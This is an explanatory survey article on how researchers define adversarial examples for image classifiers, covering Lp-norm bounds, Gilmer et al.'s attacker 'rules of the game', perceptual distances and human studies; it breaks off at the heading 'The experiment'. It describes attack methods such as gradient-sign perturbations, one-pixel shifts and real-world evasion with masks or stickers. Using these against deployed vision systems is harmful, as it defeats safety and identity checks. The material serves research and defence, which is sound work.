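# Which altered images count as adversarial examples? Perceptual distances and their limits

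## What is an adversarial image, and why must someone say which ones count?

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would see nothing wrong. In a common example, a faint change to the pixels of a panda photograph makes the classifier call it something else, although it still looks like the same panda. Such pictures matter for security, since a program that mislabels a stop sign or a face can do harm. They also matter to anyone who wants to know what a classifier has learned.

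The condition that "a person would see nothing amiss" is hard to define precisely. Anyone who wants to attack a classifier, defend it or prove it safe must first specify which alterations are allowed, in a form that a computer can check. But no formula yet describes the alterations that people cannot see. Researchers instead use stand-ins, mainly measures of how much the pixel values have changed, and have disputed how useful these stand-ins are since at least 2018.

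### Pixels, classifiers and perturbations

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, has 784 brightness values. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255, so each lies between 0 and 1 and a change of 8/255 means eight of the original steps.

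A classifier is a function F that takes an image's list of values and returns one label from a fixed set. The original image is x and the altered one is x′. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x, taken value by value.

The historical survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces attacks on classifiers back to spam filters, which senders tried to evade by rewording their messages. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013. They altered the grey levels of a handwritten "3" in small steps, each in the direction that most weakened the classifier's verdict, until the classifier read it as a "7". They capped the sum of all the changes at 5,000 grey levels, about 2.5% of the maximum possible for 784 pixels. The altered image looked only faintly like a 7.

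In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the effect in neural networks trained on photographs. They chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest perturbation that would make the network return it. For every network and every image they tried, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original by eye. They made AlexNet, then a leading network, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The size of the perturbation alone did not explain the failures. A network still got 51% of MNIST digits right under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it got none right under adversarial perturbations many times smaller.

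Neural networks are still vulnerable to adversarial images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats this vulnerability as a general mathematical property of a common type of network, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports successful attacks on current models that handle both images and text.

The two early papers used distance for different purposes. For Biggio and his co-authors, the cap on changes represented the attacker's effort, and they wrote that the right distance depends on the application. It might count altered words in spam, and in their experiment on malicious PDF files it counted added keywords. For Szegedy and his co-authors, a small distance meant that a person would not notice the change. Work on images has mostly kept that second meaning, while continuing to use distances not derived from human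 vision.

### The three-part definition

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the usual definition in three parts. Let c be the correct class of x. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

1. F(x) = c, so the classifier gets the original right;
2. F(x′) ≠ c, so it gives the altered image another label;
3. D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is some measure of distance between images and ε is a threshold.

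Anyone can check the first two parts by running the classifier, and only the third involves human judgment. The second part also depends on the third, because calling the new label a mistake assumes that c is still the correct answer for x′, and only the small distance supports that assumption. The images that satisfy the third part make up the admissible set for x, which contains the altered versions that count as fair attempts to fool the classifier. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker may do, and here it amounts to a choice of D and ε.

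A definition of adversarial images must limit how much an attacker may change, and the limit must be tight enough that the attacker can't succeed just by destroying the picture. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chowdhury and colleagues (2018), in *PPD*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel value by up to 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey rectangle, which no classifier or person could identify.

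Several authors are candid that their D is a substitute. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, begin from "visually indistinguishable", remark that human perception is hard to define rigorously, and adopt a bound on pixel changes as the most popular alternative. A medical paper, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), uses a pixel bound and then adds, as a separate requirement, that a human observer's reading of the scan must stay the same. That extra line would be redundant if the bound already guaranteed it. (Whether an admissible image must look identical to the original, keep its content or merely look genuine is itself in dispute. "Looks the same" is the strictest reading.)

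### Lp norms, with an example

The distances in widest use are the Lp norms of the perturbation. For an image with d values,

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (|x′₁ − x₁|ᵖ + … + |x′_d − x_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

When p = 2, the formula gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest term increasingly outweighs the others, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. L0 counts how many values changed. It shares the name by convention, although the formula does not cover p = 0.

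Here are two ways to alter a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The first adds 8/255 to every value, assuming none is already too close to 1. The second turns one black pixel in the original white, which changes three values from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value brightened by 8/255 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| One black pixel turned white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

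The brightening has an L2 norm of (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2, and the white dot has one of √3, or about 1.7. The brightening is therefore about seven times as large as the dot by L2, but the dot is about thirty-two times as large by L∞. An L∞ bound of 8/255 admits the brightened picture and rules out the dot, and an L2 bound of 2 does the reverse. L2 also grows with the size of the picture. Jafarnia-Jahromi et al. calculate that shifting every value by 0.5 gives an L2 norm of 14 on an MNIST digit and 27.71 on a 32 × 32 colour picture. An L2 threshold therefore means little without the image size.

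*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies its thresholds with two different arguments. The first is that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes. The paper's best-known demonstration uses an ε of 0.007, which matches the smallest bit of the image after the network's rescaling. The second argument is about legibility. On MNIST, the paper uses an ε of 0.25, about 64 steps out of 255, on the grounds that the digits are practically black and white and people can still read them after the change.

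Researchers now usually set the bound by convention. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models at an L∞ bound of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour pictures, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses models trained at 4/255 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Few papers ask people whether they can see the changes. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) did, by having six US election security experts look at examples and decide by majority vote which noise levels were imperceptible. They allowed 16/255 for one L∞ attack, twice the CIFAR-10 convention. Six people is a small panel, and a single threshold may not suit every picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the visibility of the noise varied considerably between images at the same budget.

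### Why the set must be explicit

An attack is a search, and a search needs boundaries. The simplest one, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and his co-authors, works as follows. The classifier's loss L is a number that rises as its answer gets worse. Calculus gives the gradient of L, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it makes the answer worse. The attack moves every value by exactly ε in the harmful direction:

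x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

A stronger version, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. Whenever a step leaves the admissible set, the method moves the image back to the nearest point in the set. A program can compute that point for a cube or a ball, but for "everything that looks the same", someone must first supply a formula that defines the set.

Adversarial training runs such an attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two layers,

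min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and S for the allowed perturbations. The inner part finds the worst altered version of each training image. The outer part adjusts the network until even those versions get the original label. They wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, used an L∞ bound, and left fuller notions of similarity to future research. Nobody looks at the altered images and labels them afresh. Goodfellow and his co-authors describe the procedure as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points, and "nearby" means whatever D and ε make it mean.

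According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), adversarial training and its variants remain the most widely used defences, alongside certified ones. These defences reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench* (2026), robust ImageNet models labelled between 50% and 84% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 93.58% for an ordinary reference model. Under attack at 4/255, the robust models labelled between 26% and 64% correctly. If S poorly approximates the changes people cannot see, robust models lose some of that accuracy defending against the wrong changes.

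Certificates depend on the set even more plainly. By the definition Zhang and Evans use, an image is certified robust when the set of adversarial examples within ε of it is provably empty. Shrink ε to nothing and every correctly classified image passes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain certificates by adding random noise to a picture many times and returning the label that the underlying classifier gives most often. If that label comes up with probability at least p_A and no other label exceeds p_B, then no perturbation of L2 length below

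R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the answer, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. On ImageNet they certified the correct answer for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. They also proved that these probabilities alone cannot support a larger radius. The white dot in the example above, at 1.73, falls inside the radius of 2.0. The slight brightening, at 12.2, falls far outside all of them, and the certificate gives no assurance about it.

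### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Sharif and his co-authors distinguish two requirements for a good choice of D and ε. The bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε is a necessary condition for looking the same if every image that looks the same as x satisfies it, and a sufficient condition if every image that satisfies it looks the same as x.

The bound is not necessary if some images that look unchanged lie outside it. An attacker who stays within the bound misses those images, and a defender who trains only on images within it has no protection against an attacker who uses them.

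If the bound is not sufficient, some images inside it look different from the original. An attacker may then report success with an image that anyone could see had been changed. The problem is worse for the defender, because adversarial training then teaches the network to keep the original label for images that people might label differently. Sharif and his co-authors describe this as potentially "poisoning" the network. They tested Lp norms with human participants and concluded that closeness in these norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

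Lowering ε excludes more of the visibly different images but also more of the identical-looking ones, and raising it admits more of both. Some value of ε can separate the two groups only if D places every image that looks the same closer to x than any image that looks different. If an observer misses the slight brightening but notices the white dot, no L2 threshold works, because any threshold that admits the brightening (12.2) also admits the dot (1.73). An L∞ threshold could work. If the photograph shows speckled gravel, and the observer misses the dot but notices the brightening, an L2 threshold could work and no L∞ threshold can. The true perceptual distance, d*, would get the order right for every picture and every change, but nobody knows its formula.

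Combining several distances does not necessarily correct their errors. If an image must pass two tests, the combination excludes any identical-looking image that either test wrongly excludes. If passing one test is enough, the combination admits any image that either test wrongly admits.

### Asking people: JND and 2AFC

Whether two pictures look alike depends on how people see them, so any proposed D has to be tested against experiments on people. Two ideas from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, recur in this literature.

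A just-noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change along a given direction that an observer detects. A direction is a fixed pattern of change, such as brightening every pixel equally, that varies only in strength. The same person may notice a faint change on one trial and miss it on the next, so experimenters usually report the strength that people detect half the time. A different detection rate would give a different threshold. Each direction has its own JND, and on the strictest reading, the admissible set is the region around x that these thresholds enclose. Using an L∞ bound amounts to guessing that this region is a cube, while using an L2 bound amounts to guessing that it is a ball.

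In image research, a person taking a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test sees a reference image and two distorted versions and must say which is closer to the reference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) ran this test on patches of 64 × 64 pixels in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, and people took about three seconds per answer. Such answers rank distortions but do not show at what point an image stops counting as the same, so even a distance that agreed with every answer would not determine the threshold ε.

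A second weakness is that the 2AFC question has no correct answer, and people can choose which kind of similarity to attend to, such as colour or sharpness. To check that the answers reflected something less arbitrary, Zhang and his co-authors added a same-or-different test, which does have a correct answer. A person saw the reference for one second, a blank for a quarter of a second, and the distorted patch for one second, then said whether the two were the same. Each session mixed 160 such pairs with 40 checks, 32 of them identical pairs, so that someone who always answered "different" would fail.

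They called the second test a JND test, though it recorded which of many random distortions people confused with the original, rather than raising the strength of one distortion until people noticed it. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) classes JND tests as a type of 2AFC, since both force a choice between two answers. It also notes that full-reference metrics, which score an image by comparing it with its original, fit a single distance to people's answers, largely without accounting for the uncertainty in them.

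## Must the altered image look identical, keep its content, or only look genuine?

Same-or-different tests suit a definition that requires an admissible image to look the same as its original, but many attackers don't need their images to meet that requirement. Someone who streams a stolen boxing match can visibly crop the frame, and a spammer who puts an advertisement in a picture has no original to match. Each purpose gives a different set of admissible images, so a distance that approximates one set may be useless for another.

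### Five sets of rules

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe an attack as a game between an attacker and a defender. They call any input an adversarial example if an attacker designed it to make the model err. They distinguish five sets of rules for what the attacker may do, which differ mainly in whether the attacker must start from a given image and what a person must still see in the result.

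1. *Indistinguishable perturbation.* The attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may change it only in ways that a person cannot detect. Gilmer and his co-authors offer no scenario here, because they could not find a convincing one.
2. *Content-preserving perturbation.* The attacker again receives the image but may change it visibly, as long as its content survives. A pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright detector plays by these rules. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will put up with odd cropping or an added border.
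3. *Non-suspicious input.* The attacker may submit anything that a person would take for a real input. Suppose a group of people banned from a building wants to get one member past face-recognition cameras while guards watch the door. The guards don't know the banned faces, so any disguise will do if it looks like an ordinary, mostly uncovered face.
4. *Content-constrained input.* The attacker may submit anything that carries a required payload. Email spammers build images from scratch to get an advertisement through a filter.
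5. *Unconstrained input.* The attacker may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that checks the owner's face.

Gilmer and his co-authors place indistinguishable and content-preserving changes on one continuum, because a picture that looks identical has also kept its content. Non-suspicious inputs do not fit on that continuum. A boxing match shown inside a thick purple border looks doctored even though its content is intact, and a flawless photograph of something else looks real without keeping the original content. Changing the distance limit ε therefore cannot turn a definition of content-preserving changes into a definition of non-suspicious inputs, or the reverse.

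Each case also needs its own definition of "content". Someone who posts a compromising picture to harass its subject needs that person to stay recognisable, whereas an attacker who only needs a picture of a cat can use any cat.

### Formal versions

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, formalise the strictest reading. Their perceptual threat model admits x′ as an altered version of x when

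d*(x, x′) ≤ ε*,

where d* is the true perceptual distance and ε* is the point below which people cannot tell the two images apart. They note that ε* may depend on the image. If it does, a single threshold for a whole dataset, like the customary 8/255, would be wrong for some pictures even with a perfect distance. Since nobody can compute d*, they substitute LPIPS, a distance between the internal activations of a neural network.

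Other definitions drop distance and rely on labels. Write o(x) for the correct label of x according to human judges. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, starts from an image that the classifier F gets right and counts x′ as adversarial if

o(x′) = o(x) and F(x′) ≠ o(x).

Borji allows any change that leaves the correct label the same, including rotation and blur. Borji widens the set to make the problem harder and push researchers towards different kinds of models. This condition is weaker than content preservation as Gilmer et al. describe it, because a portrait of one woman could become a portrait of another and keep the label "woman".

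Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, also drop the original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image x that the classifier labels differently from people, F(x) ≠ o(x). Their example is a stop sign made with a different font or a smaller size than the real one to fool a car's classifier, though drivers would still read it as a stop sign. They define ordinary adversarial examples as the subset that lie within ε of a correctly classified test image and that people give the same label as that image.

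An image made from scratch has no labelled original to take its label from, so Song and his co-authors asked people to label it. Five online workers labelled each image, or clicked a button if it looked illegitimate or fitted no class, and the majority decided. On ordinary MNIST digits, the result matched the official label 99.6% of the time.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) wrote similar rules for a public contest. The defender's model must say whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. The attacker may submit any picture, and wins if every human judge agrees that it clearly shows one of the two and the model confidently names the other. To stop a model from always abstaining, the rules let it abstain on at most 20% of a set of ordinary pictures. A defence that survived 90 days would win half the prize money. Because people had to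 check every submission, each team could send in only ten attacks a day.

The organisers planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that adjust pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. According to the contest's code repository, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, the main contest would begin only once defenders had conclusively beaten these attacks. One of the organisers' baseline networks scored 98.8% on the easiest warm-up test and 2.5% on the hardest.

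"Unrestricted" has since acquired other meanings. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) uses it for large, visible changes to an image that do not affect how a person would normally interpret it. In *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing such attacks on people, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) complain that the literature uses the term imprecisely and propose a testable definition. The definition starts with an image x that has exactly one correct label, which the classifier gets right. The attacker applies a transformation that cannot be characterised by an Lp bound on the pixels, and the result x′ must meet three conditions.

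- The label that people most often give x′ is the one they most often give x.
- The classifier gives x′ a different label.
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R is a person's rating of how modified an image looks, E is the average and Δ is a tolerance. They use Δ = 0.2 in their own experiments.

They call the last condition imperceptibility, but it differs from the perceptual threat model. The aim is that a person who sees x′ without x does not take it for a modified image. An altered image can therefore look nothing like its original and still meet the condition, as long as it looks no more tampered with than the originals do. Of the five rule sets, this comes closest to non-suspicious input, with the starting image and the label held fixed.

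Fazlija and his co-authors judge whether an image looks genuine against the dataset x came from. Many ImageNet photographs are old, poorly lit and low in resolution, and people may find them odd even unaltered. An altered picture with the same flaws still matches the dataset. The same approach works for cartoons or virtual-reality scenes, where photographic realism would be the wrong standard.

One drawback is that whether a picture counts depends partly on how someone made it. If an attack with an Lp bound and an attack without one produced the same pixels, only the second would yield an unrestricted adversarial example. Fazlija and his co-authors also leave out images made from scratch, for simplicity, which excludes the manufactured stop sign. They list "does not look modified" among the properties informally assumed in earlier contests, but the bird-or-bicycle rules require only that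 the judges agree on what the picture shows.

### One photograph under each definition

Take a photograph of a bicycle leaning against a white wall, and suppose that the classifier gets it right but mislabels each of these versions:

| Version | L∞ ≤ 8/255 | Looks identical | Keeps its content | Looks genuine | Clearly shows a bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole picture moves one pixel to the left | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
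| The wall turns from white to pale green | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A garish patch covers part of the wall | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| A realistic picture of a different bicycle | no | no | no | yes | yes |

Gilmer and his co-authors give the example of the one-pixel shift, which people would barely notice although it is large in every Lp norm for most images. Where the black tyre meets the white wall, the shift can turn a black pixel white, which the usual L∞ bound rules out. The test in the first column thus excludes an image that meets the strictest human standard.

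The photograph with the green wall looks genuine but not identical to the original. Anyone comparing the two would see the difference at once, but someone who saw only the altered one would have no reason to suspect it. Fazlija and his co-authors observe that a background wall looks natural in many colours, whereas a person or the sky does not. Their definition would include the shifted picture and the green wall but exclude the garish patch, and it would not cover the different bicycle.

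Laidlaw and his co-authors place patches outside their perceptual threat model because people can see them, but inside the unrestricted one because the label stays the same. The "no" under "looks genuine" applies to a patch that looks pasted on. If the attacker prints the patch as a sticker, puts it on the real wall and takes a new photograph, the result looks genuine because it is a genuine photograph. In Borji's example, a sticker placed next to a banana makes a network label the banana as a toaster.

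### Does any attacker need an invisible change?

Gilmer and his co-authors looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make undetectable changes, and found none. In many of their scenarios a subtle change would help, since the attacker could deny it more easily or use it longer before anyone noticed. But an attacker who could not make an invisible change could still succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting image.

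They also examined the motivating examples in other papers. The most common was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. An attacker who wants cars to cross the junction without stopping can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Another paper had proposed subtly altering a number plate to defeat traffic cameras. If a driver disputes a misread plate, a human reviewer will read it correctly, so a clear spray that overexposes the photograph would work better.

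Their second complaint is about the starting point. They inferred a common set of rules from more than fifty defence papers, in which the attacker receives a random test image and may add any perturbation within an Lp bound. Under these rules the attacker could also change nothing and hope that the classifier gets the image wrong anyway, which they call the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed is open to this attack, and a defence that reduces accuracy on unaltered images makes it succeed more often. They reproduce a comparison in which one defended model is better than an undefended one only if attackers who keep to the bound are present at least 7.1% of the time.

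Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees on this point in the paper itself. An attacker cares less about how many errors a classifier makes on a test set than about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method finds such errors reliably, even though its images make up an extremely small fraction of all possible images.

One experiment in the paper tests whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to content-preserving changes. Mądry and his co-authors had trained an MNIST classifier to resist L∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had yet broken it within that bound. Gilmer and his co-authors kept every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged and let the attack change the rest of the background freely. The digits stayed legible, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A cruder attack, which drew a straight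 line across the digit at a random angle, typically found an error within six tries. The classifier's makers had not claimed it would resist such changes, and handwritten digits are an unusually simple case. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that a solution for small perturbations would extend to other kinds.

More recent reports of real attacks mostly involve visible changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of the company ID.me in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. In a separate case, a man allegedly used various wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a 2.5-million-dollar fraud. The taxonomy also cites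 a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

These cases support Gilmer and his co-authors, but the sample is biased. Investigators are more likely to notice a wig than an invisible perturbation, and the phishing study examined only pages for which the detector gave uncertain results, so it excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong.

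Borji adds that when a system is built to process millions of images, nobody watches the input, so an attacker often doesn't need to hide the changes. He also quotes a logical objection from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). If an adversarial example had to be imperceptible, nobody could make one that fools people, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives.

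### The case for small perturbations

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye, Goodfellow, Mądry and others (2019) concede that Lp bounds are "highly limited" and do not match real threats perfectly, but defend them as a minimum. A model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, although robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic ones. *RobustBench* (2020), a standard ranking of defended models, likewise treats robustness to small Lp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

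The argument assumes that every image within the small bound also belongs to the realistic set, so any failure inside the bound is also a failure in the realistic set. For content-preserving attacks on uploaded pictures, this holds as long as ε is small enough to leave the content intact, which is what Sharif and his co-authors mean by a sufficient bound. It holds less well when the attacker cannot edit pixels. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign does not control the values that reach the classifier, so they cannot produce many of the perturbations inside an L∞ cube. The argument also does not settle how much accuracy on ordinary pictures a defender should give up to meet the minimum requirement of robustness within the bound.

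Carlini and his co-authors also value the bounds for their precision. A robustness claim without a stated threat model is either hard to refute or trivial to refute. To refute the claim that a defence withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker has to break the defence with a change no larger than that. Another kind of attack may show that the defence is of little use, but it does not make the claim false. By this rule, the background attack on the MNIST classifier is informative but does not count as a break.

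Two of the motives they list don't involve a criminal. One is to estimate how badly a system could fail by accident. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may find it. The other is to compare machines with people. Even when a model is more accurate than people at a task, an attacker can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing with changes that would not mislead a person.

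For comparing classifiers with people, the strictest reading of "admissible", which requires the altered image to look identical, has a clear advantage. When two pictures look identical to people but the classifier labels them differently, it must be responding to something people do not see. A wall recolored green is harder to interpret, because people notice the change too but consider it irrelevant. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) also gives more weight to the evidence that networks learn differently from people than to the security claims. It rejects most of those claims because hardly anyone had asked whether adversarial examples are more worthwhile to attackers than other attacks.

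Gilmer and his co-authors accept this motive. They suggest that researchers present defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security. In another note, Goodfellow adds that such basic research may later matter for security as well.

### How official definitions put it

The glossary in NIST's March 2025 taxonomy defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. It sets no limit on the size of the change and doesn't require it to be invisible. In the main text, Vassilev and colleagues write that attackers can change a sample's classification "often with only minimal perturbation", and that in computer vision they often design the change to be imperceptible. The word "modified" does imply an original, however. Read literally, the definition excludes spam images and manufactured stop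 signs that attackers make from scratch, both of which count under the broader definitions above.

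## Why do pixel-by-pixel distances draw the set wrongly?

An Lp norm compares each pixel of the altered image with the pixel at the same position in the original and combines the differences into one number. People don't compare pictures this way. They see the same object when it moves slightly in the frame, although most of the pixels change. If someone redraws one stroke of a handwritten digit, they may read a different digit, although most of the pixels stay the same. A bound on an Lp norm can therefore exclude images that look the same as the original and admit images that look different.

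### Small shifts and rotations

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out that a slightly rotated or shifted picture usually looks much the same to a person but can be far from the original in an Lp norm.

Sharif and colleagues measured how far small shifts and rotations move a picture from the original, using two 32 × 32 colour pictures from that work. After the change, a classifier labelled a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each pair, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ norm was at least 0.87, out of a possible 1. For pictures of this size, *RobustBench* uses bounds of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞, so these changes are about 30 times larger than either bound allows.

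Raising the threshold does not help. An L2 bound of 15.83 lets an attacker change every value by 0.286, which is enough to turn any picture whose values all lie between 0.22 and 0.78 into uniform grey. The problem is worse for fine patterns. Shifting a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, one pixel to the left turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This change has the largest possible L2 norm, but the result is still a picture of stripes.

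Engstrom and his co-authors tested classifiers on rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. They tried 775 combinations for each picture and counted the classifier as correct only if it was right on all of them. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Ten random tries per picture were enough to lower the CIFAR-10 figure to 20%. But a 30-degree rotation is easy to see, so these results concern changes that keep the content. Only the smallest rotations and shifts bear on the stricter requirement that the image look identical.

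In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) made much smaller changes. They cut a 224 × 224 window out of a slightly larger photograph and moved the window by one pixel, as if the camera had turned a little. They describe the resulting pictures as perceptually identical. An attacker who could choose among these one-pixel moves changed the labels that DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, gave to about 7% of ImageNet pictures, and those that OpenCLIP, trained on captioned images, gave to about 15%. For roughly 40% of the pictures, the move also changed which other image of the same class was nearest in the model's internal representation.

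Training only against changes within an L∞ bound gives little protection against rotations and shifts. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classified 6% of images correctly under the full search over rotations and shifts, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network got only 1% right, compared with 26% for the ordinary one. Combining pixel changes with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of their separate effects.

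### What people see inside the bound

Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants, one study each for L0, L2 and L∞, to test whether a small Lp norm guarantees that two images look alike. They showed the original and altered versions to separate groups and asked each group what the pictures showed. They didn't ask how similar the images were, because images can be similar in many ways. If the groups disagree, the images must look different. Agreement is weaker evidence, but it means the images probably look alike.

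Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten categories, and rated their confidence from one to five. One group saw unaltered images. A second saw images altered by an ordinary attack on a classifier. The third saw images about as close to the originals as the attack images, but which the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the classifier. Both classifiers were adversarially trained networks from Mądry and his co-authors, and were among the hardest to fool at the time.

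They made the misleading images differently in each study. For L0, a team member redrew 75 MNIST digits by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible and checking each attempt against the classifier. The edits changed 4.5% of the pixels on average, or about 35 per digit, slightly fewer than the automatic attack changed. For L2, they used 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and fixed the size of every perturbation at 6. The ordinary attack started from a version of the picture with a high SSIM score (structural similarity to the original), and the misleading attack started from one with a low score. For L∞, they allowed changes of up to 0.1 and nudged the SSIM score up or down after each step of the attack.

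| Bound | Accuracy on originals | On ordinary attack images | On misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. Guessing among ten digits would give 10% accuracy, so 3% means that people were reading a different digit. They were also nearly as confident as the people who saw the originals. In the other two studies, confidence on the misleading images fell to about 3 out of 5. Many of those images had probably become hard to recognise rather than convincing as something else, but they too no longer looked like the originals.

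These studies show what the bounds permit, but not that the images in earlier papers looked wrong, and Sharif and colleagues warn against that reading. An attack that searches for a classifier's mistakes isn't designed to pick images that mislead people. Ordinary L2 attack images at the same distance of 6 did not significantly reduce people's accuracy, but ordinary L∞ attack images did, even though the researchers had adjusted them to stay similar to the originals.

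The thresholds were also generous. The L2 bound was twelve times as large as the one *RobustBench* now uses, and the L∞ bound was about three times as large. Sharif and his co-authors accept that lower thresholds might make the condition sufficient, but add that they might also stop attacks from succeeding. There is some evidence that the problem persists at the usual L∞ bound for CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) had people label attack images that fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy levels off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels, though they describe this evaluation as small.

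### When do people first notice a change?

Asking people to name a picture is an insensitive test of whether they can see a change, because a viewer may notice coloured specks on a photograph of a cat and still call it a cat. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured the just-noticeable difference, using ordinary-sized photographs rather than thumbnails. Of the 32 papers on adversarial attacks they had surveyed, 27, each with more than a hundred citations, relied on pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

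They state the assumption behind this practice as a "central hypothesis". There is some p such that every original image x has a threshold r(x), and a typical observer

- sees no difference between x and x′ when ‖x′ − x‖ₚ < r(x), and
- sees a difference when ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≥ r(x).

The hypothesis is weaker than the assumption behind common practice, because it allows each image to have its own threshold. If it is true, all the just-noticeable versions of an image are the same distance from the original.

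Testing this directly would mean choosing a value of p, measuring the distances, and then starting again with another value. Sen and his co-authors found a way around this. Suppose that a perturbation changes s values, each by the same amount a, and leaves the rest alone. Then

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p).

A perturbation that changes s values by an amount a each has an Lp norm of a·s^(1/p). Two such perturbations with the same s and a therefore have the same norm, even if they change values in different places. If people start to notice both at the same Lp norm, they must start to notice both at the same a. An experimenter can check this without knowing p or the threshold. If the two values of a differ, no p above zero gives a norm with a single threshold for both perturbations.

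#### The experiment

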